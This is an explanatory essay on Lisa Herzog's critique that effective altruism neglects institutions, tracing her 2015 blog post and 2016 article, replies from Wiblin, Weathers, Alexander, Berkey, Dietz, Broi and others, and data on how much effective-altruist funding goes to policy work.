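# Lisa Herzog's critique of effective altruism's neglect of institutions

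## What did Lisa Herzog write about effective altruism, and what was it aimed at?

In two short texts from 2015 and 2016, the German political philosopher Lisa Herzog criticised effective altruism for neglecting institutions. Effective altruism is a philosophy and movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find and take the actions that help others most. Institutions here are lasting sets of formal or informal rules that structure what people can do, such as property law, markets, firms and states. Herzog argued that effective altruists picture the moral agent as an individual choosing among options and treat the institutions around that individual as fixed. Berkey (2017), in *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism*, gave the name "institutional critique" to objections like hers, which hold that effective altruism wrongly neglects changing the institutions that cause poverty and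 other harms.

### Effective altruism in 2015

Effective altruism grew out of an argument that the philosopher Peter Singer published in 1972. In "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" Singer compared a Westerner who spends money on luxuries, when it could go to people in poor countries, with someone who walks past a drowning child to keep their clothes clean. Nearly everyone condemns the passer-by, and Singer argued that the distance to a child abroad makes no moral difference. Two graduate students, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, later asked where such money does the most good. They pledged to give away whatever they earned above a set sum (£20,000 for MacAskill, £18,000 for Ord), and their charity Giving What We Can, founded in 2009, asked others for at least 10 per cent of their future income. By 2015 it had attracted more than $400 million in pledges, according to the philosopher Amia Srinivasan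 in *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, a review of MacAskill's first book. There seemed to be much room for improvement, because only a tiny share of what individuals donate reaches the world's poorest people. Gabriel, in *Effective Altruism and Its Critics*, attributed this to bad information, carelessness and parochialism.

Singer's *The Most Good You Can Do* and MacAskill's *Doing Good Better*, both published in 2015, brought these ideas to a general audience. Rubenstein (2016) points out in *The Lessons of Effective Altruism* that both men are utilitarians, who judge actions by the total wellbeing that results, though both tried to win over readers who reject that view. MacAskill's rough measure of good was the quality-adjusted life year (QALY). One QALY is a year in full health, and a year in worse health counts as a fraction of one. On the scale MacAskill used, a year with untreated AIDS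 is worth 0.5 QALYs, a year with AIDS on antiretroviral drugs 0.9, and a year of blindness 0.4.

Srinivasan compares giving the drugs to a 40-year-old with AIDS with curing a blind 20-year-old who will live to 70. The drugs raise the quality of five years by 0.4 and add five more years at 0.9, for a gain of (0.4 × 5) + (0.9 × 5) = 6.5 QALYs. Curing the blindness adds 0.6 in each of 50 years, or 30 QALYs. By this measure, someone who can do only one does more good by curing the blindness.

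QALYs alone are not enough to decide what a person should do, because somebody else might have done the same good anyway. MacAskill therefore asked readers to compare what happens if they act with what happens if they don't. A doctor in a poor country might save the equivalent of 300 lives over a 40-year career, but another doctor would probably have taken the post and saved most of the same people. A financier who gave $50,000 a year for 40 years to a charity that saves a life for about $3,400 would save around 580 people, and nobody else would have saved them. This is the case for earning to give, which means taking a high-paid job to donate much of the salary. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, which MacAskill set up in 2011, surprised some people by recommending it to graduates. By 2015 MacAskill no longer recommended the parts of banking that he thought did direct harm.

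GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, recommended several to donors. They included the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides insecticide-treated bed nets, the Deworm the World Initiative, and GiveDirectly, which gives cash without conditions to poor households in Kenya and Uganda. Scott Weathers, an effective altruist who worked on global health policy in Washington, wrote in openDemocracy's *Can ‘effective altruism’ change the world?* that GiveWell's criteria were evidence, cost-effectiveness, room for more funding and transparency. Effective altruists disagreed about GiveDirectly. Giving What We Can left it off its own list of top charities, and MacAskill thought that on balance the evidence favoured other ways of helping the poor.

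The movement had other branches by then. The Open Philanthropy Project, a collaboration between GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures, worked on issues including criminal justice and immigration policy, and a three-day conference at Google's headquarters that summer spent much of its time on existential risks, above all from artificial intelligence. Herzog discusses neither branch. She criticized the advice to individuals about where to donate, which was the part of effective altruism most newcomers met first, and the picture of society she thought lay behind it.

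### Herzog's two texts

Herzog came to the subject from work on markets and organisations. Her doctoral thesis at Oxford was on the market in the thought of Adam Smith and Hegel, and when she wrote the critique she was a postdoctoral researcher at Goethe University in Frankfurt, studying financial markets and the ethical problems of complex organisations. She is now Professor of Political Philosophy at the University of Groningen in the Netherlands. Her research there includes workplace democracy, professional ethics and the role of knowledge in democracies, according to the university's *Herzog, Prof. Lisa*.

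Herzog first published the critique as *(One of) Effective Altruism’s blind spot(s)*, subtitled "why moral theory needs institutional theory", on Justice Everywhere, a group blog she then belonged to. Berkey dates the post to October 2015. Herzog answered readers in its long comment thread, and in December it took third place in that year's philosophy prize for blog writing from the website 3 Quarks Daily. In February 2016 a revised version appeared on "Transformation", a blog within the political website openDemocracy, under the title *Can ‘effective altruism’ really change the world?* Nonprofit Quarterly reprinted that version on 24 February and Resilience on 25 February.

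Herzog joined Crooked Timber, another group blog by academics, only in January 2025, though her critique is sometimes placed there. John Q (2025) introduced her to its readers that month in *Welcoming Hannah and Lisa*. The blog had published a discussion of effective altruism's critics in 2024, *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism*, but a different philosopher, Schliesser (2024), wrote it.

The 2016 article reuses much of the post's wording, but Herzog changed more than the title. The article opens with a donor who has spare cash and many possible uses for it, including mosquito nets, courses in financial literacy, and a ballet school for children from a slum. In a new passage on measurement, Herzog then asks how anyone could compare the effects of regime change in a dictatorship with those of less factory farming, or of better schools in rural India. Philosophers and economists disagree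 even about QALYs, which she calls a relatively simple metric. She also wonders whether weighing every option would make morality too burdensome, but her main complaint is that the movement "doesn't demand enough", because it does not look at the social structures that most urgently need to change.

Herzog's 2016 article leaves out the test she had proposed in her 2015 post for whether institutions work to everyone's advantage. In the post, she wrote that asking people is not enough, since institutions may already have shaped what they want, so some idealisation is necessary. One can imagine a social contract, an agreement on the basic rules of society of the kind that Hobbes, Locke, Rousseau and Rawls described, or take the position of Adam Smith's impartial spectator, an observer with no personal stake. Many existing institutions, she wrote, fall well short of what people could endorse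 from these standpoints. In the article, she instead looks at who gains and who loses, and simply states that most institutions are defective because they serve small elites, exploit the environment and keep large numbers of people poor.

The two versions also differ in smaller ways. In 2015 Herzog urged readers to use their "local knowledge" and to change institutions from within, while in 2016 she relied largely on the word "collectively" instead. The body of the 2015 post names no individual effective altruist. The 2016 article names Singer, MacAskill and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who funded the movement, and attributes the belief in a fixed institutional order to "Singer and his colleagues". The 2015 post also ended with a joke, absent from the 2016 article, that anyone who liked could find a savvy consultant to devise a metric on which support for institution-builders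 came out as the most effective option. Herzog told a commenter that the line was meant to allow that effective altruism is in principle compatible with a focus on systemic change, meaning change to laws, policies, markets or social practices rather than direct aid to individuals.

### The argument step by step

Put together from both versions, Herzog's argument runs as follows.

1. Effective altruists start from an individual with money to spare who compares the options and picks the one that does most good. Herzog takes this to be the "economic man" of the textbooks, a chooser who maximises a given utility function, with other people's and animals' wellbeing added to the function. She finds the picture consumerist, like looking for the best value on a restaurant menu, and passive, because the donor pays some other organisation to do the helping.

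2. The picture leaves out something important about human life. Following Aristotle, Hegel and Marx, Herzog holds that human beings are social and political animals, who live in structures that they inherit from the past. Habits, narratives and emotions help to keep these structures in place, and so do formal institutions, including the rules that govern property and power. The structures in turn influence what people prefer and decide.

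3. A good human life, in which people can meet their basic needs and have some autonomy, depends on institutions that work to everyone's advantage. Most existing institutions do not.

4. Institutions are hard to change, because people are creatures of habit and because powerful interests defend the present order. But human beings made them and can remake them. Someone who takes them as given will see each individual as powerless before the system, able only to spend some money on repairing its worst damage in other parts of the world. Herzog thinks effective altruists make this assumption, and in 2015 she called it the most dangerous one in their worldview.

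5. People can seldom change institutions alone. They need ties of solidarity with others, and they need to use the knowledge and the room for action that they have where they are. A view that begins and ends with the individual's choice makes this possibility hard to see.

6. Being a moral agent therefore takes more than giving money away. People share responsibility for the institutions they belong to, at work as well as in private life, and Herzog compares them to a crew who must repair their ship "plank by plank" while sailing on it. They may go on donating. When they do, they should ask whether a cause helps to build better institutions, challenges existing power, and strengthens the moral and civic capacities of people whom the present order disadvantages.

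### Other critics of the time

Herzog joined a debate that had already begun. In July 2015 the *Boston Review* published a forum on effective altruism, with responses from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Angus Deaton, among others. The same month it ran an article by Emily Clough on the movement's "political blind spot", a phrase close to Herzog's own title. Herzog credits Deaton with observing that one of the greatest responsibilities of people in the West is to deal with the harmful structures of "capitalism-gone-wild". Her closest ally is Srinivasan, who complained that MacAskill's book does not address the deep sources of global misery, including debt, war, imperialism and the international system of trade and finance, and that the movement had so far left institutions as they are. Srinivasan also called effective altruism "profoundly individualistic", because it theorises about the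 individual and treats everything else as background. The 2015 post cites Srinivasan for the related idea that it matters morally that the life in which one acts is one's own, but the 2016 article omits the citation. The objection is older than the movement. Berkey traces an early version to Paul Gomberg's "The Fallacy of Philanthropy" (2002), which discusses efforts to relieve hunger and criticises Singer's 1972 article and later work by the philosophers Peter Unger and Garrett Cullity.

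## Does effective altruism take existing institutions as given?

Herzog wrote that effective altruism's "most dangerous underlying assumption" is that people have to accept the present institutional order. She quoted no effective altruist who said so, but inferred it from the advice they gave. If the system is fixed, all an individual can do is pay to repair the worst damage. Effective altruists advised people to do this, so Herzog concluded that they took the system as fixed.

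The inference has a gap, because people can have other reasons for paying for repairs. Tom Parr pointed out in the first comment under Herzog's post on Justice Everywhere that an effective altruist might believe institutions can change and still think the money needed to change them would do more good elsewhere. Or they might pursue reform by other means, such as voting, and keep their donations for other things. Parr thought this a more charitable reading. It is also a more natural one, since people who give to a food bank aren't denying that the government could raise benefits.

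### Can anyone measure institutional change?

Herzog's second argument for the same complaint starts from her doubt, in the 2016 article that Nonprofit Quarterly reprinted, that anyone can compare regime change and better schooling on one scale. If donors are supposed to rank their options but can rank only some of them, they will tend to leave out the others, however important those are. This argument does not depend on what effective altruists believe about institutions.

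Gabriel, in *Effective Altruism and Its Critics*, explained how effective altruism could come to take institutions as given. Effective altruists looked for large problems with proven remedies, and they preferred proof from randomised controlled trials, which give a treatment to randomly chosen people or villages and compare them with the rest. Such trials can test deworming pills, because there are thousands of villages to compare, but not a nationwide campaign or a reform that takes decades. All but one of the top charities of GiveWell and Giving What We Can worked on neglected tropical diseases, where trials are plentiful. Gabriel worried that campaigners are bound to fall short if evaluators ask them for the same kind of proof.

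The choice of unit can also count against institutional work. In its early years, GiveWell relied heavily on the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), a relative of the QALY that measures the burden of illness and early death. DALYs leave out rights and goods such as autonomy. Gabriel illustrated the omission of rights with an imagined country where dangerous factories have lifted many people out of poverty but killed some of their workers. Campaigners could probably get a safety law passed, but some people would lose their jobs. Gabriel believed that most effective altruists would refuse to fund the campaign, even if they had nothing else to fund, because the gains in income outweigh the harm. Someone who thinks that workers have a right to safe conditions would reject that trade-off. Herzog raised a similar doubt in her comment thread, asking whether some of these problems involve things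 that people should simply not do, whatever the total benefit.

Effective altruists conceded much of this. Scott Weathers, replying to Herzog in openDemocracy, agreed that no universal measure exists. He quoted Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, who thought that converting everything into DALYs hid the hard questions because it applied a single set of philosophical values to both sides of a comparison. GiveWell also used the wider criteria described earlier, including transparency and room for more funding, and had formally distanced itself from the DALY by the time Gabriel wrote. The Open Philanthropy Project had used natural experiments (changes that researchers did not arrange) to conclude that campaigning for prison reform in the United States was cost-effective.

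Weathers offered expected value in place of a single health measure. An action's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, so a reform that will probably fail can still have a high expected value. Gabriel cites an estimate that trade protectionism costs people in the world's poorest countries about $100 billion a year. Suppose a campaign costing $1 million had one chance in 10,000 of ending that loss for a single year. Its expected benefit would be $100 billion ÷ 10,000, or $10 million, ten times its cost. The probability is invented, and in real cases somebody has to guess it, but the method itself does not favour bed nets over trade policy.

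Expected value calculations account for uncertainty about whether a reform will succeed, but Herzog's question was about the value of success, which has to be estimated separately. The trade example avoids this problem because its benefit is already in dollars. Nobody has a similar figure for the end of a dictatorship, or for what Srinivasan called an "unrecognisably different world". The measurement objection is therefore weak for tariff reform or a new banking rule, and much stronger for the deeper changes that Herzog and Srinivasan had in mind.

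### The replies by example

Some effective altruists said they were already working on institutions. Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours made this case in *Effective altruists love systemic change* (2015), three months before Herzog's post. He called the idea that effective altruists opposed systemic change "bizarre on its face", since people who want to do the most good will change laws if that does the most good. He listed the Open Philanthropy Project's work on immigration, criminal justice and macroeconomic policy, a website that made the case for open borders, lobbying for farm animals, and Giving What We Can's meetings with the British government about aid. When a commenter sent Herzog the article, she called it the strongest commitment to systemic change she had seen from effective altruists.

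The list is very uneven. One item was a start-up that spent a summer testing whether commenting on US government consultations was worthwhile. Another was GiveWell's effort to make charities more open with donors, which is systemic change only in a loose sense. But Wiblin's explanation of the movement's reputation was plausible. Earning to give had dominated the press coverage, and researchers had started with bed nets because the evidence there was strongest. He added that effective altruists are seldom radicals, and that he preferred gradual improvements to a mostly market-driven economy. Herzog's complaint about "capitalism-gone-wild" was partly a disagreement with that preference, which examples of modest reforms don't resolve.

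Weathers's examples, from early 2016, are more concrete:

- The Humane League, an animal charity founded by the effective altruist Nick Cooney, campaigned against factory farming, and in 2015 companies including McDonald's and Costco agreed to cage-free egg policies.
- Lincoln Quirk co-founded Wave, an app for sending money abroad that charged 3 per cent in fees where larger companies charged 10. On a transfer of $200 the family at the other end would get $14 more.
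- Weathers himself lobbied in Washington for the Reach Every Mother and Child Act, which would have let the US aid agency make evidence and impact primary considerations in its health spending.

The egg campaigns are the best evidence against Herzog, because activists acted together against large companies and changed their rules. The aid bill was an attempt to change how a government agency spends, which is institutional work on any definition, though a bill is not yet a law. Wave is a harder case. Weathers calls it a new and better institution, and a firm is an institution, but Wave competes within the existing market without changing its rules, so it is close to what Herzog meant by working inside the system.

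The blogger Scott Alexander, who had no affiliation with the organised movement, took the opposite line from Wiblin and Weathers. He accepted that effective altruists favoured systemic change, and this worried him. In *Beware Systemic Change* (2015), published on Slate Star Codex, he separates "man versus nature" problems, such as disease, from "man versus man" problems, such as the minimum wage. Nobody campaigns for malaria, but if one group of altruists raises $10 million for the Democrats and another raises $10 million for the Republicans, neither party gains an advantage, and $20 million that could have treated the sick has been spent.

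Much of Alexander's post is a dialogue, in which one speaker objects that effective altruists are mostly educated and left-leaning, so their money would go largely to one side and would not cancel out. The other replies that they might all back the wrong side, as clever, well-meaning people did when they admired the Soviet Union in the 1920s. Friedrich Engels, a forerunner of earning to give, worked in a Manchester firm he disliked in order to support Marx, and the speaker thinks the result was mass murder. Taking a side could also divide the movement, because people who disagree about immigration can buy bed nets together but may not stay together if the movement takes a position on it. Alexander later added a note saying that he was no longer sure of the argument about cancelling out, and that other factors could outweigh the harm to the movement.

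When a commenter raised the $10 million example, Herzog replied that the argument depended on empirical evidence and that its conclusion might vary between countries and elections. She also had more than elections in mind. She wrote that people can make a difference in their daily lives, above all in their jobs, and that this can matter as much as giving money. This is a fair answer to the example, which is about campaign money, but a weaker answer to the general worry, since an employee who pushes a company towards greener policies will usually have opponents too.

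### What Herzog meant by a "blind spot"

Earlier in the same thread, a reader, Kyle, had objected that effective altruism doesn't rule out any theory of institutions, so he could not see where the blind spot was. Herzog answered that she meant effective altruists had neglected institutional questions "relative to [their] real life importance", not that there was an incompatibility in principle. Berkey later argued that the institutional critique does not count against the movement's principles, while Broi, in *Summary of my academic paper "Effective Altruism and Systemic Change"*, argued that the fault lies in its methods.

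The clarification changes what would refute Herzog. If her claim is that effective altruists think nobody can change institutions, then Wiblin's list refutes it. So does Alexander's post, since there would be no point in warning people off revolutions that could never happen. But if her claim is that effective altruists neglect institutions, examples are not enough to refute it, because a movement can fund ten good campaigns and still neglect campaigning. One would have to know how much of the movement's effort goes to institutions and how much should.

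Kyle saw that this made the critique less distinctive. He wrote that effective altruists who favour political reform already complain that other effective altruists underrate it, and that those who favour animals or poverty relief make the same complaint about their own causes. On the clarified reading, Herzog had joined an existing argument within the movement. But her February 2016 article, published after this exchange, still makes the original charge, now against Singer and his colleagues. Weathers answered that version with counterexamples, which was a reasonable reply.

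### How much money goes to institutional work?

The largest funders' accounts provide evidence on part of the clarified claim. GiveWell tracked $110.1 million in donations to its recommended charities in 2015, including $54.1 million to GiveDirectly and $38.3 million to the Against Malaria Foundation. The Open Philanthropy Project made 20 grants totaling $6.4 million, most of them for policy work. They included $1 million for the Fed Up campaign on US monetary policy, $900,000 for a campaign to close the Rikers Island jail in New York, and $360,000 for research on immigration policy.

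If all 20 grants count as policy, they made up 5.5 per cent of the two sums together. The share falls to about 4.5 per cent if we exclude a $2,000 history prize and the largest grant, which was $1.2 million for reducing risks from artificial intelligence. Good Ventures had also conditionally approved about $10 million in grants that it had not yet made. Including them all would bring the share to at most 13 per cent.

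So Herzog was right about where the money went in 2015, at least for these two funders. But GiveWell's staff were already putting more effort into the Open Philanthropy Project, the branch that funded policy, than into the branch that recommended bed nets. GiveWell estimated that about two thirds of its own $3.4 million in expenses that year supported the Open Philanthropy Project, and only a third supported its work on top charities.

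The sums were far larger by 2025, when effective-giving organisations moved about $2 billion, up from $1.2 billion in 2024, according to *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (2026). About half came from Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. GiveWell, now a separate organisation, directed $427 million in its 2025 financial year, according to its *Metrics Report 2025*. Malaria took 39 per cent of this and vaccination 12 per cent. The report has no category for policy, though it mentions that some grants "promote policy change". The closest category, health systems strengthening, received about $4 million, or 1 per cent. GiveWell spent $53 million on urgent needs created by cuts in foreign aid. Herzog could fairly call this repairing the damage of a political decision, though patients could not reasonably be expected to wait for governments to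 reverse it.

Coefficient Giving does much more on policy, but its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives no total for it. The letter lists two housing reforms, City of Yes in New York and SB 79 in California, among the organisation's biggest successes. Coefficient Giving's grantees had campaigned for both, and it expects them to allow hundreds of thousands of new homes. Its Abundance and Growth Fund, which builds on this housing work and on innovation policy, is to spend $120 million over three years, according to the encyclopedia article *Coefficient Giving*. That averages $40 million a year, six times everything the Open Philanthropy Project granted in 2015, but only about 4 per cent of what Coefficient Giving directed in 2025.

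The breakdown also includes AI policy. Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* records a 2025 grant of $11.5 million over two years to that think tank, again more than all 20 of the 2015 grants combined. The $157 million that Coefficient Giving spent on technical AI safety in 2025 should not be counted, because it paid for research.

Spending on policy work and spending on GiveWell's recommendations are both growing in 2026. Coefficient Giving appointed its first managing director of public policy, who oversees US AI policy and the Abundance and Growth Fund, and another managing director for global health and development policy. It also raised its commitment to GiveWell's recommendations for the year from $175 million to $1 billion. Its largest grant ever, made jointly with GiveWell, was $276 million for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, more than twice the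 three-year budget of the Abundance and Growth Fund. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports that GiveWell expected its own grants to approach or pass $1 billion. Policy work will probably get more money than in any earlier year, but quite possibly a smaller share of the total.

The exact share of the movement's funding that goes to institutional change cannot be calculated, because the available tallies sort grants by cause, not method. *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (Jacco 2025) uses categories such as global health and animal welfare, each of which can include both direct aid and lobbying. One reader of that tally warned that the public database it relied on might lack half of the 2025 grants on global catastrophic risks. Another doubted that anyone could say which funders belong to effective altruism.

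Better records would not settle whether effective altruists neglect institutions. Spending is a poor measure of effort here, because a think tank with thirty staff costs far less than bed nets for a whole country, and funders' accounts don't cover people who go into politics or the civil service. Some policy grants also support changes unlike those Herzog wanted. Looser building rules may lower rents without giving poor tenants any more power, whereas the campaign to close Rikers Island is much closer to what she described. Above all, she said that effective altruists neglect institutions relative to their importance, and that importance can't be measured from any funder's accounts. Someone who agrees with Herzog that bad institutions are what keep people poor will find 5 per cent far too little, but someone who thinks that most campaigns fail could find it generous, and could reasonably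 put aid first while reform is unlikely.

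## Is effective altruism too individualistic to account for collective action?

Herzog thought that effective altruists misunderstood how reform comes about, because they start from a view of the person that leaves little room for acting with others. A movement could make this mistake even if it spent half its money on reform.

### Economic man and the social animal

In her post on Justice Everywhere, Herzog described this picture as one of "single individuals, with independently formed utility functions". A utility function gives each possible outcome a number for how much the person values it, and economic man chooses the option with the highest number. Herzog's effective altruist differs from him only in also counting the wellbeing of other people and animals.

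In the model of economic man, people form their preferences independently of institutions, which affect only what they can get. Herzog thought that institutions also help form the preferences. This is an old idea. Aristotle held that people develop fully only in a political community, Hegel that they become free through institutions such as the family, the market and the state, and Marx that they make their own history, but under conditions they inherited. Herzog added that history and psychology support this tradition, though she named no studies.

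If she is right, employees who have never had a vote on how their firm is run may not want one. Her account also explains why people can seldom change institutions alone. Everybody's habits help to sustain an institution, so one person who breaks them usually achieves little, but many people who break them together may end it.

### Perry's and Kyle's objection

Tomer Perry, commenting on the 2015 post, thought that Herzog had conflated two disputes, one between economists and sociologists about how to explain behaviour and another between utilitarians and their opponents about what people ought to do. A utilitarian could side with the sociologists, believe that institutions largely determine how people behave, and therefore might spend all their time and money on changing institutions, unless the returns were too low. Perry was no great fan of utilitarianism, and he suspected that utilitarianism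 was Herzog's real target. Kyle, the reader who had questioned the "blind spot", made a similar point. He saw little in common, except the word "utility", between microeconomists, who describe people satisfying their preferences, and utilitarians, who tell people to promote happiness.

Herzog conceded to Kyle that accepting one theory does not commit anyone to the other. But she thought the two were deeply similar and shared a history, since one can put either private preferences or everybody's happiness into the same function and maximise it. In reply to Perry, she argued that once we take people's social ties into account, a reasonable consequentialism (the view that results decide what is right) starts to look like an ethics of duties. Courts, for example, depend on witnesses who tell the truth even when a lie would do some good. A simple utilitarian may find such a duty odd, but it helps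 maintain an institution that benefits everyone. Herzog accepted that good outcomes could ultimately justify these duties. When Perry pressed her, she replied that she was more interested in the visions of society that people implicitly draw on, which she thought had more argumentative force than fine theoretical distinctions.

Herzog allows outcomes to justify duties, so she cannot fault effective altruists simply for caring about outcomes. Perry was right that the economist's model and the utilitarian's morality differ. The comparison between them supports only a practical objection, that people who reason like economic man will overlook what they could achieve with others.

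### Berkey's test

Berkey examined Herzog's version closely, and six consecutive footnotes in his article cite her post. He attributed four core commitments to effective altruism, which come to roughly this:

- **EA1:** Well-off people have very strong moral reasons to devote significant resources to important problems such as global poverty.
- **EA2:** Improvements in people's welfare or quality of life are a source of such reasons.
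- **EA3:** People have strong reasons to prefer the efforts that promote the relevant values most efficiently.
- **EA4:** They should use the best available evidence and careful argument to find out which efforts those are.

Nothing in the list of effective altruism's core commitments favours charities over campaigns. Berkey argued that the institutional critique needs two claims, IC1 and IC2, to count against effective altruism. Together they amount to the view that individuals have good moral reasons to put money or time into some institutional reforms that effective altruism's core commitments rule out supporting. He thought that no version of the critique makes both claims plausible. If joining a campaign would do the most good, someone with these commitments should join. If it would do less good than funding bed nets because too few other people will join, it is hard to see why anyone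 should prefer it.

A critic might reply that the rich have a collective obligation to reform unjust institutions, and that each of them must therefore do their part. A collective obligation is a duty that people hold as a group and that no member can fulfil alone. Berkey assumed that groups can have such duties, but used a case called Drowning Children to argue that their members need not always act on them. Five children are drowning in one place, and it takes three people paddling out together to save them. Two more are drowning elsewhere, and one person alone can save both. The three bystanders ought to save the five. But if one of them knows that the others will not help, she should rescue the two, because paddling out alone would save nobody.

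In his other case, Collective Pain Infliction, by contrast, every switch that somebody turns on makes a victim's pain perceptibly worse. A person who leaves her switch off spares the victim some pain whatever the others do. An effective altruist can explain why she should do her part even if nobody else does, because her own choice makes a difference.

Drowning Children is a good counterexample to the claim that people must do their part regardless of what others will do. It fits Herzog's case less well, because the bystander knows that the others will not paddle and cannot change this. Institutions often explain why people won't help. Employees may keep quiet about a dangerous practice because the firm can dismiss them, but each one who speaks up makes it safer for the next. Suppose the bystander could try to persuade the other two to paddle, but if she failed, it would be too late to save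 the two children she could have saved alone. If her probability of success were *p*, she would save 5*p* children on average, so she should try whenever *p* is above 0.4.

That is still an expected value calculation, which Berkey could accept without giving up any of the four commitments. He said that effective altruists might be obligated to devote most of their time to institutional reform. So the case does not refute his main conclusion, but someone who treats other people's conduct as fixed, as the bystander has to, will undervalue organising. Herzog could make that complaint without rejecting effective altruism. Berkey read her as rejecting it, which is understandable given what she published, but she had already conceded in her comments that effective altruism was compatible in principle with systemic change.

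### Can one person's contribution matter?

Many people feel that one more marcher or voter makes no difference. If they are right, individuals who ask what difference they make would never join a mass movement. The philosopher Hilary Greaves addressed this worry in *Doing good together*, a talk at an effective altruism conference. She imagined a supermarket that orders 25 more chickens each time it has sold 25. Most shoppers who buy one change nothing, but one in 25 triggers the slaughter of 25 more. A shopper who does not know how many others will buy one should therefore expect to cause (24/25 × 0) + (1/25 × 25) = 1 death, the same as if she had bought the bird from a farmer who killed it for her.

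About 250,000 people joined the March on Washington in 1963, and none of them knew how large the crowd would be or how large it had to be to succeed. Each could therefore estimate the value of joining as a small chance of being decisive multiplied by a very large benefit. Greaves concluded that people can see the case for political action without asking what the group can achieve, although imagining a million people doing the same may help them judge it. Her argument works for a cause that might be close to having enough supporters. When a cause plainly has far too few, the chance that one more will matter is close to zero, and whether it is worth joining depends on who else might be persuaded.

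### Dietz's two donors

The philosopher Alexander Dietz thought that donors who reason individually can fail even when they could succeed together. In *Effective Altruism and Collective Obligations* (2019), he imagined two donors who can each give to GiveDirectly or to a campaign to lift immigration restrictions. Each gift to GiveDirectly lifts one person out of poverty. The campaign lifts millions out of poverty, but only if both donors support it.

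| | Bob gives to GiveDirectly | Bob gives to the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice gives to GiveDirectly** | 2 people | 1 person |
| **Alice gives to the campaign** | 1 person | Millions |

If both donors give to GiveDirectly, each does the most good they can given the other's choice, but they leave millions in poverty whom they could have helped by switching together. Allan Gibbard and Donald Regan had used cases like this against act-utilitarianism, the view that each act should have the best consequences available.

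Dietz concluded that effective altruists also have a collective obligation to do the most good they can together. He did not think this changes anyone's individual obligations. As Regan had shown, whenever a group achieves the best outcome it can, each member has also done the best they could, because otherwise the group could have done better. In Dietz's view, then, effective altruism is incomplete but correct about what individuals should do. To act on the collective obligation, people could use what economists call team reasoning, which means asking what the group should do and then doing one's own part. They could still hold back if they expected the others not to do theirs.

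It was harder to say whether effective altruists had ever been in this position. Dietz noted that members of Giving What We Can had donated about $25 million to charities they thought highly effective, and that they might have spent it on opposing Brexit or Donald Trump in 2016. But Hillary Clinton's campaign lost despite outspending Trump's by about $370 million.

Berkey replied that Herzog and others had made a different critique from Dietz's, because they seemed to reject what effective altruism tells individuals to do, whereas Dietz accepts it. This is right, at least about Herzog, who wanted people to behave differently at work and in their private lives. Berkey also argued that effective altruism is a social movement and so isn't at fault for being incomplete in Dietz's sense.

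In *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*, the philosopher Antonin Broi doubted that team reasoning adds anything. He argued that if Alice does not expect Bob to support the campaign, team reasoning gives her no reason to support it either. If she does expect it, ordinary individual reasoning already gives her a reason to join him. This doesn't quite settle the matter, because Alice needs some basis for her expectation, and Bob may be waiting to see what she expects. Broi acknowledged that the answer depends on unresolved questions in decision theory.

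His practical objection is stronger. Real donors can talk to each other, so if a joint gift would help millions, Alice has a strong individual reason to call Bob. Effective altruists have an online forum and regular conferences, and Weathers had already told Herzog in openDemocracy that they "prioritize coordination". Broi also thought that elections don't fit the table. In a campaign that already has plenty of money, one more donor should expect to raise the chance of victory slightly, and several donors should expect to raise it by roughly the sum of their effects, so the chance doesn't jump when the second donor joins.

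Stephanie Collins challenged Berkey's verdict more directly in *Beyond Individualism*. She argued that citizens and employees inherit duties from their state or employer, and that these duties carry some weight even when the organisation won't change. For example, a citizen should campaign for a good candidate even if an evil rival is almost sure to win. Collins drew a comparison with Huckleberry Finn, whose respect for the enslaved Jim is to his credit even when he acts against it. In the same way, members who do their part are a good aspect of a state that does wrong. She accepted that a large enough benefit elsewhere could outweigh such a duty. The comparison is weakest on how much the duty weighs, since we can admire Huck's sympathy without thinking he should have cultivated it instead of saving someone's life.

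### Broi's objection to the movement's methods

Broi thought Dietz had noticed something important but misidentified its cause. Effective altruists usually assume diminishing returns, meaning that the more money a problem has already attracted, the less the next dollar will achieve. MacAskill made this a rule of thumb for comparing causes, and it is the main reason the movement looks for neglected ones. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another effective altruist, compared doing good to prospecting for gold, where the first people to arrive find nuggets on the ground. Broi added that a much larger seam might lie deep below, and that it might be better to ignore the nuggets and dig for it.

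His example changes the numbers in a game like Dietz's. One donor to an ordinary charity produces 0.6 units of good, and a second raises the total only to 1. A reform produces nothing with one donor and 2 units with two. If Alice and Bob each ask what their own gift will add, they will choose the charity, where Alice adds 0.6 and Bob 0.4, and produce half the good they could have. To find the better option, somebody has to ask what their combined money could buy. They may also have to save until they have enough, which makes no sense if returns always diminish.

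Taking the easy gains first can make reform harder. Broi cites Joshua Kissel's point that when a charity provides a service in place of the state, the poor people most likely to lobby the government may start to lobby the charity instead.

This is the most useful version of Herzog's complaint, because it describes a specific mistake effective altruists could make by their own standards. But Broi did not argue that any worthwhile reform of this kind exists, or that the movement's researchers apply the assumption so rigidly. People usually don't know where the threshold is, so expected returns may diminish even when actual returns jump. A single large funder is also much less exposed to the problem than Alice and Bob, because it can pay for a whole campaign itself.

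In a forum discussion, *My new article on EA and the systemic change objection*, Timothy Syme argued that effective altruists reach the wrong conclusions about what works because they ignore "systemic evidence", such as historical analysis and political economy. He thinks that organised collective efforts usually bring about the most significant social changes, and that a paper or two won't persuade people who don't already believe this. One reader replied that many effective altruists do believe it and are trying to build a movement themselves. Another said the difficulty was finding a theory of social change convincing enough to act on.

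### Crary's deeper objection

On all these accounts, effective altruists could fix the problem by coordinating better or looking at more evidence. The philosopher Alice Crary denied this in *Against 'Effective Altruism'* (2021). She allowed that replies like Berkey's were valid to some extent, but thought they left unexamined whether causal effects are the right standard for judging attempts to change a society's norms.

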